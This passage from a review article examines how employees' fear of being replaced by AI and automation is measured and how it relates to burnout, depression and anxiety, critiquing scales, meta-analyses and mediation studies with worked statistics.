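In the main sample, which left out the extra respondents recruited for that comparison, 17.2% scored above the midpoint of 3 for global insecurity and 45.3% for content insecurity. (The article's discussion gives slightly different figures, 16.5% and 46.7%.) The five content statements are about expecting change, seeing certain tasks become irrelevant and needing training. None mentions fear or worry, and a software developer could agree with all of them without being afraid, so the content figure does not show that nearly half of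 British employees were afraid.

By contrast, four of the six global statements begin with "I am worried" or "I am afraid", which matters for the results on burnout. The table gives standardised coefficients adjusted for age, gender and occupational position.

| Predictor of burnout | Entered alone | With the other half of the scale | With job insecurity as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global occupation insecurity | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
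| Content occupation insecurity | 0.27 | 0.09 | −0.02 |

Roll and colleagues think global insecurity matters more because losing an occupation is worse than seeing it change. That is plausible, but the scale's wording could also explain the result, because the half that predicts burnout is also the half that mentions worry.

The last column shows whether the new scale measures anything beyond ordinary job insecurity, which the first STARA study left open. Age, gender and position explained 4% of the variation in burnout, and adding the two kinds of job insecurity raised this to 24%. Adding both parts of the new scale raised it to 25%, and the extra 1% came from global insecurity. For work engagement, meaning energy, dedication and absorption in one's work, neither part made a significant difference once job insecurity was in the model.

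A carefully built scale of technological insecurity added very little (1%) to two good measures of job insecurity. Brougham and Haar found a larger addition, 6% for depressed mood, but they studied a different outcome and controlled for job insecurity with only three questions. In the British survey, the strongest predictor of burnout was fear of losing valued features of the job (0.36), which Brougham and Haar's question about job security doesn't address directly. Their 6% might have shrunk if they had controlled for this fear. But if fear of automation causes job insecurity, controlling for job insecurity removes part of the effect being studied. The 1% estimates what technological fear adds on its own, and the total effect of that fear could be larger.

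### What the rival scales cover

Researchers can also study fear of replacement with several other questionnaires. *Curriculum satisfaction and pre-service teachers' social–emotional competencies* describes the original AI Anxiety Scale as having 21 statements in four parts, only one of which is about job replacement. Roll and colleagues found that just two of the six statements in that part were about AI taking away jobs. They also examined techno-insecurity, a component of technostress, which is the strain of struggling to adapt to changing technology at work.

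Most of the AI awareness scales closely resemble the original. Stadnicka and Ingram list one that replaces "STARA" with "AI" in all four statements and another for hotel workers that includes being "quite pessimistic about my future in this hotel". A version about job losses more generally has three statements, one of which is reverse-scored and is about being glad of the free time that technology brings.

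The newest approach divides the threat into parts. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* measures four perceived threats among 2,257 employees and argues that fear of displacement is only one way AI can seem threatening.

| Measure | Subject of the statements | Difficulty as a measure of fear of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| STARA awareness | Replacement of one's job; worry about one's tasks, organisation and industry | Mixes belief with worry and omits the occupation |
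| Occupation Insecurity Scale, global part | The occupation disappearing, or having to leave it | Mostly worry |
| Occupation Insecurity Scale, content part | Changing tasks and a need for training | People may welcome the change |
| AI Anxiety Scale, job-replacement part | Dependence on AI and loss of reasoning (two), a lazier society (one), AI replacing humans (one), AI taking jobs (two) | Mostly about society |
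| Techno-insecurity | Threatened job security (one), updating skills to avoid replacement (one), relations with co-workers (three) | Mostly about colleagues |
| AI awareness, threat versions | The STARA statements, reworded for AI or robots | Same mixture as the original |
| Multidimensional AI threat | More tasks, less control, devalued skills, lower standing | Job loss is not one of the four parts |

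A single total score for "AI threat" would have hidden a difference in the study of 2,257 employees. People who thought AI was adding to their tasks and responsibilities used it more often and had used it for longer. Those who felt it threatened their status tended to use it less, although this second pattern was not consistently significant.

*Adapting the threats of artificial intelligence scale to Turkish* compared a scale of perceived AI threats with a measure of AI anxiety. The correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.20, so a person's score on one is a poor predictor of their score on the other.

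Labels can also end up on the wrong scale. Stadnicka and Ingram found a hotel study whose "robot awareness" scale included the claim that robots would be able to win back a dissatisfied guest. The study credited two of that scale's statements to Brougham and Haar, but the STARA statements, with "robots" substituted, were in a separate scale called "robot-induced unemployment", which the study used as its outcome. Anyone who searched for results on robot awareness would have picked up the wrong variable.

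### When "awareness" means knowledge

The word "awareness" causes the most damaging confusion, because scales that use it measure different things. In *Artificial Intelligence Awareness Scale Development Study*, Kaya and Bayram (2025) interviewed people, wrote 41 statements and reduced them to 13, which they tested on employees in healthcare, car manufacturing and logistics. This is roughly the procedure that Roll and colleagues wanted for STARA. But Kaya and Bayram meant their scale for purposes such as assessing how aware people are of AI and what training they need. *The Mediating Role of Self-Regulation and Artificial Intelligence Awareness* describes an "AI awareness" scale for teenagers in which perceived risk is one of four parts, alongside interest, perceived benefit and knowledge of how to use AI.

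The meaning of "STARA awareness" also seems to have changed between studies. Al (2025), in *The Relationship Between STARA Awareness, Psychological Empowerment and Organizational Identification*, surveyed 350 middle and senior managers in Turkish tourism. Those with more STARA awareness felt more competent and autonomous and identified more with their organisations. In earlier research in New Zealand, higher scores were associated with weaker commitment to the employer. Al describes the variable as awareness of the technologies, so high scores may reflect familiarity with useful tools, which would explain the positive results. Managers may also have less to fear than the people they manage. In either case, the study is not evidence that fear of replacement makes employees feel empowered.

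Wang, Zhan and Yu (2024), in *The influence of AI awareness on employee's psychological and behavioral outcomes*, complain that researchers use different names for an ambiguous concept, and they propose a new definition. They define AI awareness as employees' perception of how AI affects their attitudes, behaviour, well-being and working environment, for better or worse. This definition covers people who see AI as an opportunity, but it also makes well-being part of the concept. If a questionnaire includes items about AI harming respondents' well-being, any correlation between its scores and poor well-being is partly due to both measuring well-being.

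Using one term for different things is especially risky when someone combines studies. Suppose fear of replacement correlates 0.30 with burnout in one study, and knowledge of AI correlates −0.20 with burnout in another study of equal size. A reviewer who pooled them as two studies of "AI awareness" would report an average correlation of 0.05 and might conclude that awareness hardly matters, even though each study found a correlation. The only safe way to decide which results belong together is to read the statements in each study's scale.

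### Still no formal validation

Roll and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the original four-statement scale had not been formally validated, and no one seems to have validated it since. Researchers have translated and adapted it many times. For *Insights into the relationship between usability and willingness to use a robot*, two bilingual experts translated the questionnaires into Persian and agreed on a version with the researchers, and another translator put it back into English. This process checks whether the Persian statements mean the same as the English ones, but it can't show whether either version measures anything beyond ordinary job insecurity.

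For a proper test, researchers would give the same people the four STARA statements, measures of both kinds of job insecurity and the Occupation Insecurity Scale. They could then compare a model in which the STARA statements form their own factor with one in which those statements share a factor with fear of job loss. They could also check whether the belief statement predicts burnout or anxiety without the three worry statements. Roll and colleagues could have run this test in their 2020 survey by adding only the four STARA statements.

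## How strongly is it linked to anxiety, depression and burnout?

Most correlations between fear of replacement and poor well-being fall between about 0.2 and 0.35, which is roughly what researchers find for ordinary job insecurity. Researchers have studied burnout the most. Very few studies have measured anxiety, although it is the outcome most people would expect.

A meta-analysis averages the results of earlier studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Jiang, Long and Hu (2024), in *工作场所人工智能应用对员工影响的元分析*, pooled 150 results from 64 studies of AI in the workplace. They sorted 85 outcomes into four groups: positive behaviour, negative behaviour, positive psychology and negative psychology. Workplace AI had an average correlation of 0.27 with negative psychology (95% interval 0.14 to 0.39), based on 47 results covering 19,902 people. It also correlated with positive psychology,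 such as engagement and job satisfaction, at 0.22.

The 0.27 average mixes employees who use helpful software with employees who fear it, so it is not an estimate for STARA awareness. Jiang and colleagues set out to pool studies of AI use, but some of the studies they included had measured perceived threat, among them Brougham and Haar's first study and others on STARA awareness and AI awareness.

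The outcomes are just as mixed. The negative group has 26, including depression, emotional exhaustion and burnout, but also workload, role conflict, job insecurity and the wish to quit. Only two are forms of anxiety, although the article's summary lists anxiety among the things AI provokes. Both are anxiety about the technology itself (AI and service robots), so they don't show whether an employee is generally tense, and neither has its own pooled figure.

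Results also varied enormously from study to study. Almost 99% of the variation between them was more than chance differences between samples would produce. On the converted scale used earlier for intervals, the average is 0.277 with a standard error of about 0.069, and the true results of different studies have a standard deviation of 0.46. The range in which the true result of a new study would probably fall is

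$$0.277 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.46^2+0.069^2}$$

which converts back to correlations from about −0.56 to 0.83. The average is fairly precise, but it's a poor guide to what any particular study will find.

The correlation varies partly with how researchers measured AI. When employees rated it themselves, its correlation with negative psychology was 0.35 (33 results), compared with 0.08 (14 results) when researchers measured it objectively. Studies of perceived threat belong in the first group. People's views of AI may matter more than how much of it is around them. But when employees rate AI themselves, they also rate their own mood, and using the same person for both ratings can by itself raise the correlation.

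The kind of AI seemed to matter too. Systems that take over routine work, such as sorting robots and driverless delivery vehicles, had a correlation of 0.38 with negative psychology. The correlation was 0.21 for tools that assist employees and 0.20 for tools that extend what employees can do, and neither was clearly different from zero. This fits the idea that replacement is what upsets people, although the intervals for the three correlations overlap a lot.

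### What researchers have measured

*Employee well-being in robot, artificial intelligence and service automation-integrated workplace* (Saraswati, Fajrianthi and Sami'an, 2025) reviewed 35 studies published between 2018 and 2025. The studies had between 120 and 21,689 participants, and most took place in Asia. All relied on questionnaires that employees filled in about themselves. The same researchers followed this review with a meta-analysis in *Cogent Psychology* in 2026.

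The researchers also rejected 31 of the 80 articles they read in full because those 31 did not measure well-being. Their abstracts had all seemed relevant, so it is easy to overestimate the amount of evidence from a literature search.

In *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout*, Fang, Han and Ma (2026) reviewed 43 studies, 20 of which measured burnout or one of its recognised parts. Only three of the 20 treated AI awareness as a perceived threat. Most of the others examined particular tools or systems, such as software that writes up a doctor's notes or algorithms that direct delivery riders. Fang and colleagues judged the studies too different to pool.

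Results in healthcare are mixed. In a randomised trial with 66 practitioners, note-writing software reduced exhaustion and disengagement from work. Among 263 clinicians in another study, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after they started using such software, though the study had no comparison group. But among 6,726 Chinese radiologists, those who used AI had about 20% higher odds of burnout. A doctor might be glad to be rid of paperwork and still worry about what the software will take over next, but none of these studies measured whether people feared for their jobs.

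### The correlations themselves

The table gives the most useful individual results. The New Zealand figures come from Brougham and Haar's first study, the British one from Roll and colleagues' survey, the Romanian ones from Lițan's *Mental health in the "era" of artificial intelligence* (2025), and the Pakistani ones from a survey included in Fang and colleagues' review.

| Country | Sample | What the researchers measured | Outcome | Correlation |
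|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 120 service employees | STARA awareness | Depressed mood | 0.25 |
| New Zealand | Same | Same | Cynicism | 0.33 |
| New Zealand | Same | Same | Career satisfaction | −0.32 |
| Romania | 217 adults | Techno-insecurity, applied to AI | Anxiety symptoms | 0.23 |
| Romania | Same | Same | Depressive symptoms | 0.24 |
| Britain | 1,373 employees | Global occupation insecurity | Burnout | 0.35 (adjusted $\beta$) |
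| Pakistan | 300 employees | Exposure to AI and automation | Burnout | 0.54 |
| Pakistan | Same | Same | Anxiety | 0.58 |
| Pakistan | Same | Same | Stress | 0.72 |

Only the New Zealand study used the STARA scale. The other three used related measures. The Pakistani study measured exposure, which is the furthest of these from fear of replacement.

### Burnout and emotional exhaustion

Burnout is the most studied outcome, mainly because of research in China. The three studies of AI awareness in Fang and colleagues' review covered 432 hotel employees, 434 university teachers and 303 private-sector employees. All three found more burnout or exhaustion among people with higher awareness. The private-sector study, *Association between AI awareness and emotional exhaustion*, measured exhaustion specifically.

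A fourth Chinese study falls outside that review, which covered only articles in English. Meng and Xu (2024), in *人工智能警觉对员工工作倦怠的影响研究*, surveyed employees of technology companies and also found that higher AI awareness went with more burnout. The review by Saraswati and colleagues also left out articles in other languages. Both reviews may have missed a good deal of research, since the subject is studied so heavily in Asia.

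The link is therefore consistent in direction, but its size is less certain. The British coefficient of 0.35 comes from the largest sample in the table, and it fell to 0.12 once Roll and colleagues accounted for ordinary job insecurity. The Pakistani correlation of 0.54 is much higher but comes from a single survey of 300 people.

Some studies found no direct link between AI and burnout. Generative AI use was not significantly related to burnout among 197 Australian workers, and neither was AI adoption among 416 South Korean professionals once the researchers allowed for job stress. These results don't contradict the Chinese ones, because using AI, or working for a firm that has adopted it, is different from expecting to lose your job to it.

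### Depressed mood

The two correlations for depression are almost identical, at 0.25 in New Zealand and 0.24 in Romania. This is encouraging because the studies used different questionnaires and were about nine years apart. Some of the agreement must be luck, though, because both estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the Romanian correlation, based on 217 people, runs from 0.11 to 0.37, and the New Zealand interval is wider.

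Lițan's sample also included non-workers. She recruited 217 adults online during the winter of 2024–25, of whom 143 were employees. Most of the others were students or freelancers, and a few were retired or unemployed. Her measure of threat, techno-insecurity, is mostly about relations with colleagues, so someone could score fairly high by feeling outclassed by co-workers who are better with technology.

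### Anxiety and stress

Only two correlations in the table, 0.23 and 0.58, are for anxiety, and neither comes from a study that used the STARA scale. The New Zealand surveys gave no figure for anxiety. Fang and colleagues' review lists only one of its 20 burnout studies, the Pakistani survey, as also measuring anxiety.

Researchers have often inferred anxiety rather than measured it. *Influence of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Awareness on Employee Creativity* reasons that employees who worry about being fired "inevitably have a feeling of anxiety, stress, or burnout". That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't show how strong the link is. Scale names can also mislead, because "replacement anxiety" is usually a measure of the perceived threat of being replaced. A study can therefore have "anxiety" in its title without measuring how anxious people feel from day to day.

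The two available figures are far apart. The Romanian correlation has a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.36, so chance in that sample can't explain the gap between it and the Pakistani figure of 0.58. The Pakistani correlation with stress, 0.72, is even harder to believe. It would mean that differences in exposure to AI and automation account for about half of the variation in stress, with pay, managers, workload, home life and everything else accounting for the other half. Respondents who tend to agree with every statement, or who are generally unhappy at work, could easily push a correlation that high.

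Much larger surveys have not found such a strong link. In one with about 20,000 people in each round, exposure to AI or robots was not associated with higher stress, and in several analyses it was associated with lower stress. Another study in the same review found that workers at risk of automation had less stress but poorer health and lower job satisfaction. These results make 0.72 look like an outlier, but the studies also measured exposure rather than fear, so they can't show how stressful the fear is.

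In the Romanian data, anxiety correlated at 0.30 with feeling that AI invades one's life and at 0.27 with feeling that it forces one to work harder and faster, both slightly above the 0.23 for techno-insecurity. People who scored high on one of these pressures tended to score high on the others, so a study that measures only worry about replacement may partly pick up annoyance with technology in general.

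### Satisfaction and general well-being

Studies in this area measure job satisfaction fairly often, but they usually relate it to exposure to technology rather than fear of it. Schwabe and Castellacci's Norwegian survey is the most relevant large study. Fang and colleagues describe a study in which job satisfaction rose with exposure to AI up to a point and then fell, with the turning point depending on workers' skills. A linear correlation would miss most of this pattern.

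Life satisfaction has had little attention. The 28 positive psychological outcomes in Jiang and colleagues' meta-analysis include several kinds of well-being, but not life satisfaction. This gap matters because someone can dislike the prospects in their job and still be content with life as a whole.

Studies of general well-being have found both positive and negative links. *The Dual-Edged Sword Effect of Human–Robot Collaboration on Migrant Workers' Well-Being* surveyed 382 migrant workers in Chinese factories in two stages. Those who worked more closely with robots tended to worry more about losing their jobs, which was associated with lower well-being, but also to see their work as more decent, which was associated with higher well-being. Because these links run in opposite directions, a study that reported only the overall link between working with robots and well-being might have found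 very little.

*Can RAISA (Robot, Artificial Intelligence, and Service Automation) Influence Employee Well-Being* found that among 154 young employees in and around Jakarta, Indonesia, those with higher awareness had better psychological well-being. This seems to contradict most of the other results. The study linked awareness to the career opportunities people saw ahead of them. Here too, "awareness" seems to mean something closer to familiarity or optimism than to fear.

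### Replacement anxiety under algorithmic management

In algorithmic management, software assigns tasks, monitors workers and rates their performance. *The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health* (2026) surveyed 338 Chinese employees about how much of this they experienced. The researchers proposed that such management takes away people's control over their work, which makes them more afraid that AI will replace them, and that this fear harms their health.

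The researchers measured replacement anxiety with four statements based on Brougham and Haar's scale, covering replacement, devalued skills and limited career prospects. As they had proposed, employees who felt more managed by algorithms reported poorer well-being, and frustrated autonomy and replacement anxiety each explained part of this link, both separately and in sequence. The researchers based the order of these steps on theory, and because the study was cross-sectional, the data fit other orders too. For example, someone already afraid of replacement may well find the same software more controlling.

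The label "physical and mental health" is also too broad for the outcome. The study used the WHO-5, five statements about good mood, energy and interest in life, and had no measure of physical health. The original WHO-5 asks how often people have felt this way, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers asked how far people agreed, from 1 to 7, so norms for the original scale don't apply.

They made this change to keep the answer format the same throughout the questionnaire, but they later list the use of different answer formats as one of their precautions against common-method bias. The two claims can't both be true, and a uniform format makes it easier for people to answer every question in the same way.

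The sample is also odd. The researchers looked for people in industries such as delivery, ride-hailing and manufacturing whose work is assigned, monitored or evaluated by algorithms. Yet almost 16% of the respondents had a doctorate and 15% were senior managers. Replacement anxiety was associated with lower well-being in this group, but the group doesn't much resemble the drivers and couriers most people would associate with algorithmic management.

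### Is it worse than other fears about work?

Research on job insecurity provides a benchmark. *Job insecurity and mental health* (Llosa, Menéndez-Espina and colleagues, 2018) pooled 56 samples with 53,405 people from studies published between 2005 and early 2016. The average correlation between job insecurity and poorer mental health was 0.21. The table's figure for life satisfaction refers to lower satisfaction.

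| Outcome | Samples | People | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 11 | 16,684 | 0.21 | 0.16 to 0.25 |
| Anxiety | 7 | 2,677 | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.24 |
| Emotional exhaustion | 7 | 3,350 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.39 |
| Life satisfaction | 6 | 2,349 | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| General psychological well-being | 25 | 28,347 | 0.22 | 0.19 to 0.25 |

The differences between outcomes were small enough to be due to chance. Here too, there was far less data on anxiety than on depression, so the shortage of anxiety data is not limited to research on technology.

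Fear of technology has slightly stronger correlations with depression and anxiety than job insecurity does, but the difference may not be real. Its correlations with depression are 0.25 and 0.24, compared with 0.21 for job insecurity, and the lower of its two correlations with anxiety is 0.23, compared with 0.17. Some of the job insecurity studies used only a single question, which tends to give weaker correlations. Without those studies, job insecurity's average correlation with depression rises to 0.23. A study would need about 17,000 people to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.25 from one of 0.23, and Brougham and Haar had 120.

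STARA awareness and job insecurity are better compared in the same people, since differences in country, questionnaire or year then can't explain the result. In the first New Zealand study, the correlation with depressed mood was 0.07 higher for STARA awareness than for job insecurity. The 95% interval for that gap, calculated from the published correlations, runs from about −0.16 to 0.30, so either fear could have the stronger link. In the British survey, by contrast, fear of losing valued features of the job predicted burnout better than fear of losing the occupation.

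There's no good evidence that fear of losing a job to technology is worse for people than fear of losing it for other reasons. The two seem about equally bad, and because they overlap, their figures shouldn't be added together.

### Why these figures say little about clinical disorder

Lițan measured anxiety and depression online with the DASS-21, a questionnaire on which people rate how far statements about their emotional state apply to them. She refers to the scores as "disorders", but the averages were 5.1 for anxiety and 3.8 for depression, each on a scale from 0 to 21. A correlation in such a group largely reflects differences between people with few symptoms and people with somewhat more, so the same 0.23 could occur in a sample where nobody had an anxiety disorder.

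Llosa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation in mental health, yet they write of "devastating effects". Their overall measure also includes life satisfaction and emotional exhaustion, which are not clinical disorders.

A worked example shows what a correlation of this size could mean for people with serious symptoms. Suppose that 10% of employees score above some high cut-off for anxiety, and that fear of replacement correlates with anxiety at 0.23. If both scores follow the usual bell curve, the cut-off lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average. For someone whose fear is one standard deviation above average, the chance of being over the cut-off is

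$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{1.28-0.23}{\sqrt{1-0.23^2}}\right)\approx 0.14$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. For someone one standard deviation below average, the chance is about 0.06. A rise from 6% to 14% would matter a great deal across a large workforce, at least if the fear caused it. But 86 out of 100 of the more fearful people would still be below the cut-off, so their fear is a poor way to pick out who is unwell. Even those above it would need a clinical assessment before anyone could call their anxiety a disorder.

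The same caution applies to "AI replacement dysfunction", a proposed label for distress about being replaced by AI. It is not a recognised diagnosis. To justify making it one, researchers would have to show that the people it describes differ in some useful way from people with an anxiety or depressive disorder who also worry about AI. Correlations between questionnaires can't show that. If Ana's fear of the invoice software kept her from sleeping or working for months, a clinician could already assess her for existing disorders.

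## How might a perceived threat wear people down?

The correlations don't show why the prospect of losing a job would exhaust someone who still has it. To explain this, researchers mostly borrow from four older theories about stress and employment. The theories overlap a good deal, and following one person through all four is the easiest way to see how they differ.

So far, Ana has doubted that the invoice software could do her job. Now suppose a new version also chases missing deliveries, and she watches it do most of her week's work in a trial. Her employer has told her nothing about what happens next.

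### Judging the threat

Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman argued that stress depends on how people judge, or "appraise", an event and their ability to deal with it. In primary appraisal, Ana considers what she has at stake, such as her income or her standing as the person who knows the suppliers. In secondary appraisal, she considers what she can do about it. In *Dynamics of a Stressful Encounter* (1986), Folkman, Lazarus and colleagues mention changing the situation, accepting it, seeking more information and holding back from acting impulsively. Ana could apply for a job in purchasing or ask her manager what the firm is planning.

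The two appraisals together determine whether she sees mainly a threat (possible harm or loss) or a challenge (possible gain). The textbook chapter *Fear, Anxiety, and Stress* classifies threat as an anticipatory appraisal because the harm has not happened yet. This fits research on STARA awareness, since nearly all the respondents still have their jobs.

In this theory, coping is a person's constantly changing effort to manage demands that strain or exceed their resources. Ana may feel calm after talking to her manager and frightened again after reading the news, even though the software hasn't changed. A single questionnaire captures only one moment in this process.

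The STARA scale also leaves out secondary appraisal. None of its four statements is about whether the respondent could cope. Two clerks who strongly agree with all four get the same score, even if one has a second trade to fall back on and the other has nothing. If Lazarus and Folkman are right, the two clerks' stress levels should differ a lot.

### Expecting a loss

Conservation of resources theory, which the psychologist Stevan Hobfoll proposed in 1989, assumes that people try to gain, keep and protect their resources, meaning the things they value. *Assist me or replace me?* (2024), a Chinese study of employees who work with AI, lists three causes of stress under this theory: people's resources are in danger, they have already lost them, or their efforts have brought no return. Only the first applies to Ana so far, and her resources include more than money. *Job Replacement Anxiety and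 Approach-Avoidance Job Crafting* (2026) counts job stability, occupational identity, the value of one's skills and chances to develop among the things people fear losing to AI.

The prospect of loss drains Ana because protecting resources uses up other resources. If she spends her evenings on a bookkeeping course, she has less time for sleep and her children, and is then less able to deal with the next problem. People who start with few resources get into difficulty sooner. Losses also weigh more heavily than gains in this theory, so a promise of more interesting work may not make up for the fear of losing the old work.

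The theory is hard to refute because almost anything a person values can count as a resource. *Assist me or replace me?* uses it to predict that threatened employees will retaliate against their employer, while *Job Replacement Anxiety and Approach-Avoidance Job Crafting* uses it to predict that they will reshape their own jobs. Both may be true of different people, but since the theory fits either result, it needs something more to predict which one Ana will choose.

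### Too many demands, or a broken promise

The job demands-resources model divides the features of a job into demands, which take sustained effort and can wear people out, and resources, which help people do the work and learn. For Ana, uncertainty about the software and having to learn how to use it are demands. Retraining, a supportive manager and a say in how the firm uses the software are resources. With enough of them, the same threat should wear her down less.

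Without them, strain can lead to more strain. Bakker and Demerouti (2018), in *Multiple Levels in Job Demands–Resources Theory*, describe a loss cycle in which strained employees undermine themselves and add to their own demands. A tired Ana might approve the wrong invoice and spend the next morning correcting it. This cycle is close to the spiral of losses in Hobfoll's theory. Hobfoll, Halbesleben and colleagues (2018), in *Conservation of Resources in the Organizational Context*, describe that theory as largely the basis of the job demands-resources model.

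Psychological contract theory is about the unwritten expectations that employees and employers have of each other. According to *Algorithmic anxiety* (2026), employees expect fair treatment, job security and chances to develop in return for loyalty and effort, and they can experience layoffs due to AI as violations of trust. Suppose Ana turned down another job two years ago because her manager hinted at a promotion. The promotion wasn't in her written contract, but when the firm tests software that could replace her, she may feel that it has broken its word. In this account, the harm comes from the betrayal, and she may be angry as well as anxious.

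### Where the theories disagree

All four theories predict that people who feel more threatened will, on average, feel worse, so finding that correlation doesn't favour any one of them over the others. They differ on what should ease or worsen the distress.

If another company offered Ana a job at the same pay, she would be much better able to cope with losing her current one, so appraisal theory implies much less stress. Conservation of resources theory also implies some relief, though she would still lose her colleagues and the contacts she spent years building. Psychological contract theory gives little reason to expect relief, because if she thinks her employer broke a promise, an offer from another company doesn't change that.

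The theories disagree more sharply about loyalty. In the job demands-resources model, a good relationship with the employer is a resource, so it should make the threat less harmful. But a loyal employee also has more reason to feel betrayed, and *Assist me or replace me?* predicts that betrayal will grow with the strength of the psychological contract. If researchers measured loyalty before a firm announced new software, the first theory would predict that loyal employees suffer less from the news, and the second that they suffer more.

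No study of STARA or AI awareness seems to have run a test like this. In their review, Wang and colleagues describe explanations based on resources, stress, psychological needs and the fit between people and their surroundings, but don't report any test of one against another. Individual studies also tend to combine theories. The most detailed test of a possible mechanism is Zheng and Zhang's (2025) study of exhaustion in Chinese private companies, which uses appraisal, conservation of resources and job demands-resources theory to justify different steps in that mechanism.

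### From insecurity to family life to exhaustion

Zheng and Zhang proposed that employees who expect AI to replace them feel less secure in their jobs. Insecure employees then put more time and effort into keeping those jobs, their work intrudes on family life, and they end up emotionally exhausted. Ana, for example, might stay late to prove her worth, miss dinner with her children and wake up tired. The researchers surveyed 303 employees in August 2024, using four statements about AI awareness and separate questions on insecurity, interference with family and exhaustion.

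Their analysis extends the multiplication that Khalifa and Shehata used for the wish to quit. With one mediator, path $a$ runs from the predictor to the mediator, and path $b$ runs from the mediator to the outcome among people with the same score on the predictor. The indirect effect is $a \times b$. Whatever remains is the direct effect, usually written $c'$, so the total is

$$c = c' + ab$$

The simplest route from AI awareness to exhaustion in this study goes through job insecurity alone. Employees one standard deviation higher on AI awareness scored about 0.655 standard deviations higher on insecurity (path $a$). Among people who were similar on the other measured variables, those one standard deviation higher on insecurity scored 0.341 standard deviations higher on exhaustion (path $b$). Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of 0.223 standard deviations between AI awareness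 and exhaustion.

The route through both mediators is a serial path, with three steps to multiply. The middle one, from insecurity to interference with family, was 0.436, and the last, from interference to exhaustion, was 0.381:

$$0.655 \times 0.436 \times 0.381 \approx 0.109$$

So an employee one standard deviation higher on AI awareness would be expected to score about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on exhaustion through this chain. The table compares this effect with those through the other routes.

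| Route from AI awareness to exhaustion | Calculation | Size | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through job insecurity only | 0.655 × 0.341 | 0.223 | 34.4% |
| Through interference with family only | 0.413 × 0.381 | 0.157 | 24.2% |
| Through insecurity, then interference | 0.655 × 0.436 × 0.381 | 0.109 | 16.8% |
| Direct | | 0.159 | 24.5% |
| Total | | 0.648 | 100% |

The researchers used bootstrapping to estimate how precise these products were. They drew 5,000 new samples of 303 from the original respondents, allowing repeats, and recalculated the product for each sample. The serial path had a 95% interval of 0.047 to 0.170, so it is unlikely to be zero. But we can't tell from the interval whether insecurity came before exhaustion.

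The first step, path $a$, may also partly reflect a single fear that the questionnaire measured twice. AI awareness correlated 0.659 with job insecurity, close to the 0.71 that Lingmont and Alexiou found, and one insecurity statement was about anxiety over losing one's job in the future.

The simple correlation between AI awareness and exhaustion was also unusually strong, at 0.649 compared with the usual range of 0.2 to 0.35. The researchers excluded the most obvious careless answers by removing people who gave the same answer throughout, left questions blank or took less than 52 seconds over the 26 questions. They describe their sampling as random, but the respondents were volunteers from several companies, so the figure may not hold for other employees.

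### From exhaustion to working badly

If fear of replacement exhausts people, it may also change how they behave. *Assist me or replace me?* studied counterproductive work behaviour, meaning acts that harm an employer or are meant to. The researchers paid to recruit 327 people in eight industries, including sales, manufacturing and logistics, and used all four of Brougham and Haar's statements, replacing "STARA" with "AI". They proposed that AI awareness weakens the psychological contract and exhausts people, and that both effects lead to worse behaviour.

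The coefficients here are in points on the 1 to 5 scales, so they can't be compared directly with Zheng and Zhang's standard deviations. Someone one point higher on AI awareness scored about 0.448 points higher on counterproductive behaviour. The route through exhaustion accounted for 0.350 × 0.237, or 0.083. The route through the psychological contract accounted for

$$(-0.224) \times (-0.159) \approx 0.036$$

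which is positive because awareness went with a weaker contract and a weaker contract went with worse behaviour. A serial path through the contract and then exhaustion added 0.022.

The three routes add up to 0.141, or 31.5% of the total. The article at one point attributes this 31.5% to the serial path alone, but that path's share is only 4.9%. Over two-thirds of the link runs through neither mediator and remains unexplained in this study.

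The exhaustion route is more than twice the size of the contract route, but this doesn't clearly favor resource theories over psychological contract theory. The two intervals overlap (0.041 to 0.125 for exhaustion and 0.005 to 0.069 for the contract), and none of the contract questionnaire's nine statements mentions broken promises. They include feeling part of a team, having a reasonable chance of promotion and having a clear career path. Anyone who expects AI to replace staff will probably doubt their chances of promotion, whether or not they feel betrayed.

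The behaviour questions, which include working more slowly than necessary and taking an unnecessary break, have a similar weakness. The researchers interpret such behaviour as a kind of aggressive defence by people whose resources are running out, but people also slow down because they are tired. The statements about criticising company policies and speaking poorly of the organisation fit retaliation better, and reporting their results separately would have helped distinguish it from tiredness.

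Other researchers have tested similar chains. *Assist me or replace me?* cites research by Teng and colleagues on hotel staff, in which AI awareness was linked to brooding about work, then to exhaustion, and then to withdrawal from work. Li and Sun describe Chinese research in which exhaustion linked AI awareness to depression, and other research in which people with higher awareness more often hid knowledge from their colleagues. Exhaustion is the final outcome in one study and a cause in another because the researchers started with different questions.

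### Anxiety against empowerment

AI at work could also wear people down in one way and strengthen them in another. Wu (2026), in *Corporate sustainability and artificial intelligence-enabled workforce transformation*, tested a model with both paths on 530 Chinese employees who had some experience of AI or automation. Both paths start from AI integration, meaning how far AI has become part of a person's work, and fear of replacement comes in at the next step.

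On the harmful path, employees who reported more AI integration were more anxious about AI (0.493), more anxious employees felt less secure in their jobs (0.587), and those who felt less secure had lower well-being (−0.521). The measure of well-being covered purpose, emotional balance, coping and relationships. The product of the three coefficients is −0.151.

On the helpful path, employees with more AI integration felt more able to adapt to changes in their work (0.641). Those who felt able to adapt also felt more empowered (0.672), that is, they saw their work as meaningful and themselves as competent, independent and influential. Empowered employees had a better opinion of their employer's corporate sustainability (0.438), meaning its long-term economic, environmental and social conduct. The product of these three values is 0.189.

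The two paths end in different outcomes, so these figures don't show that the benefits outweigh the harm. An employee can approve of the firm's energy policy and still sleep badly. Wu's model has no path from empowerment to well-being, which a proper comparison would need.

The harmful path has a more serious problem, which is that its coefficients don't match the article's table of correlations. When a variable has only one predictor in a model like this, the standardised coefficient must equal the correlation between the two. Job insecurity is the only listed predictor of well-being, with a coefficient of −0.521, but the table gives a correlation of +0.512. Taken literally, that correlation means that employees who felt more insecure also felt better. The figures for AI anxiety and job insecurity also differ (a coefficient of 0.587 and a correlation of 0.744). Unless there is an explanation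 for these differences, the −0.151 deserves little weight.

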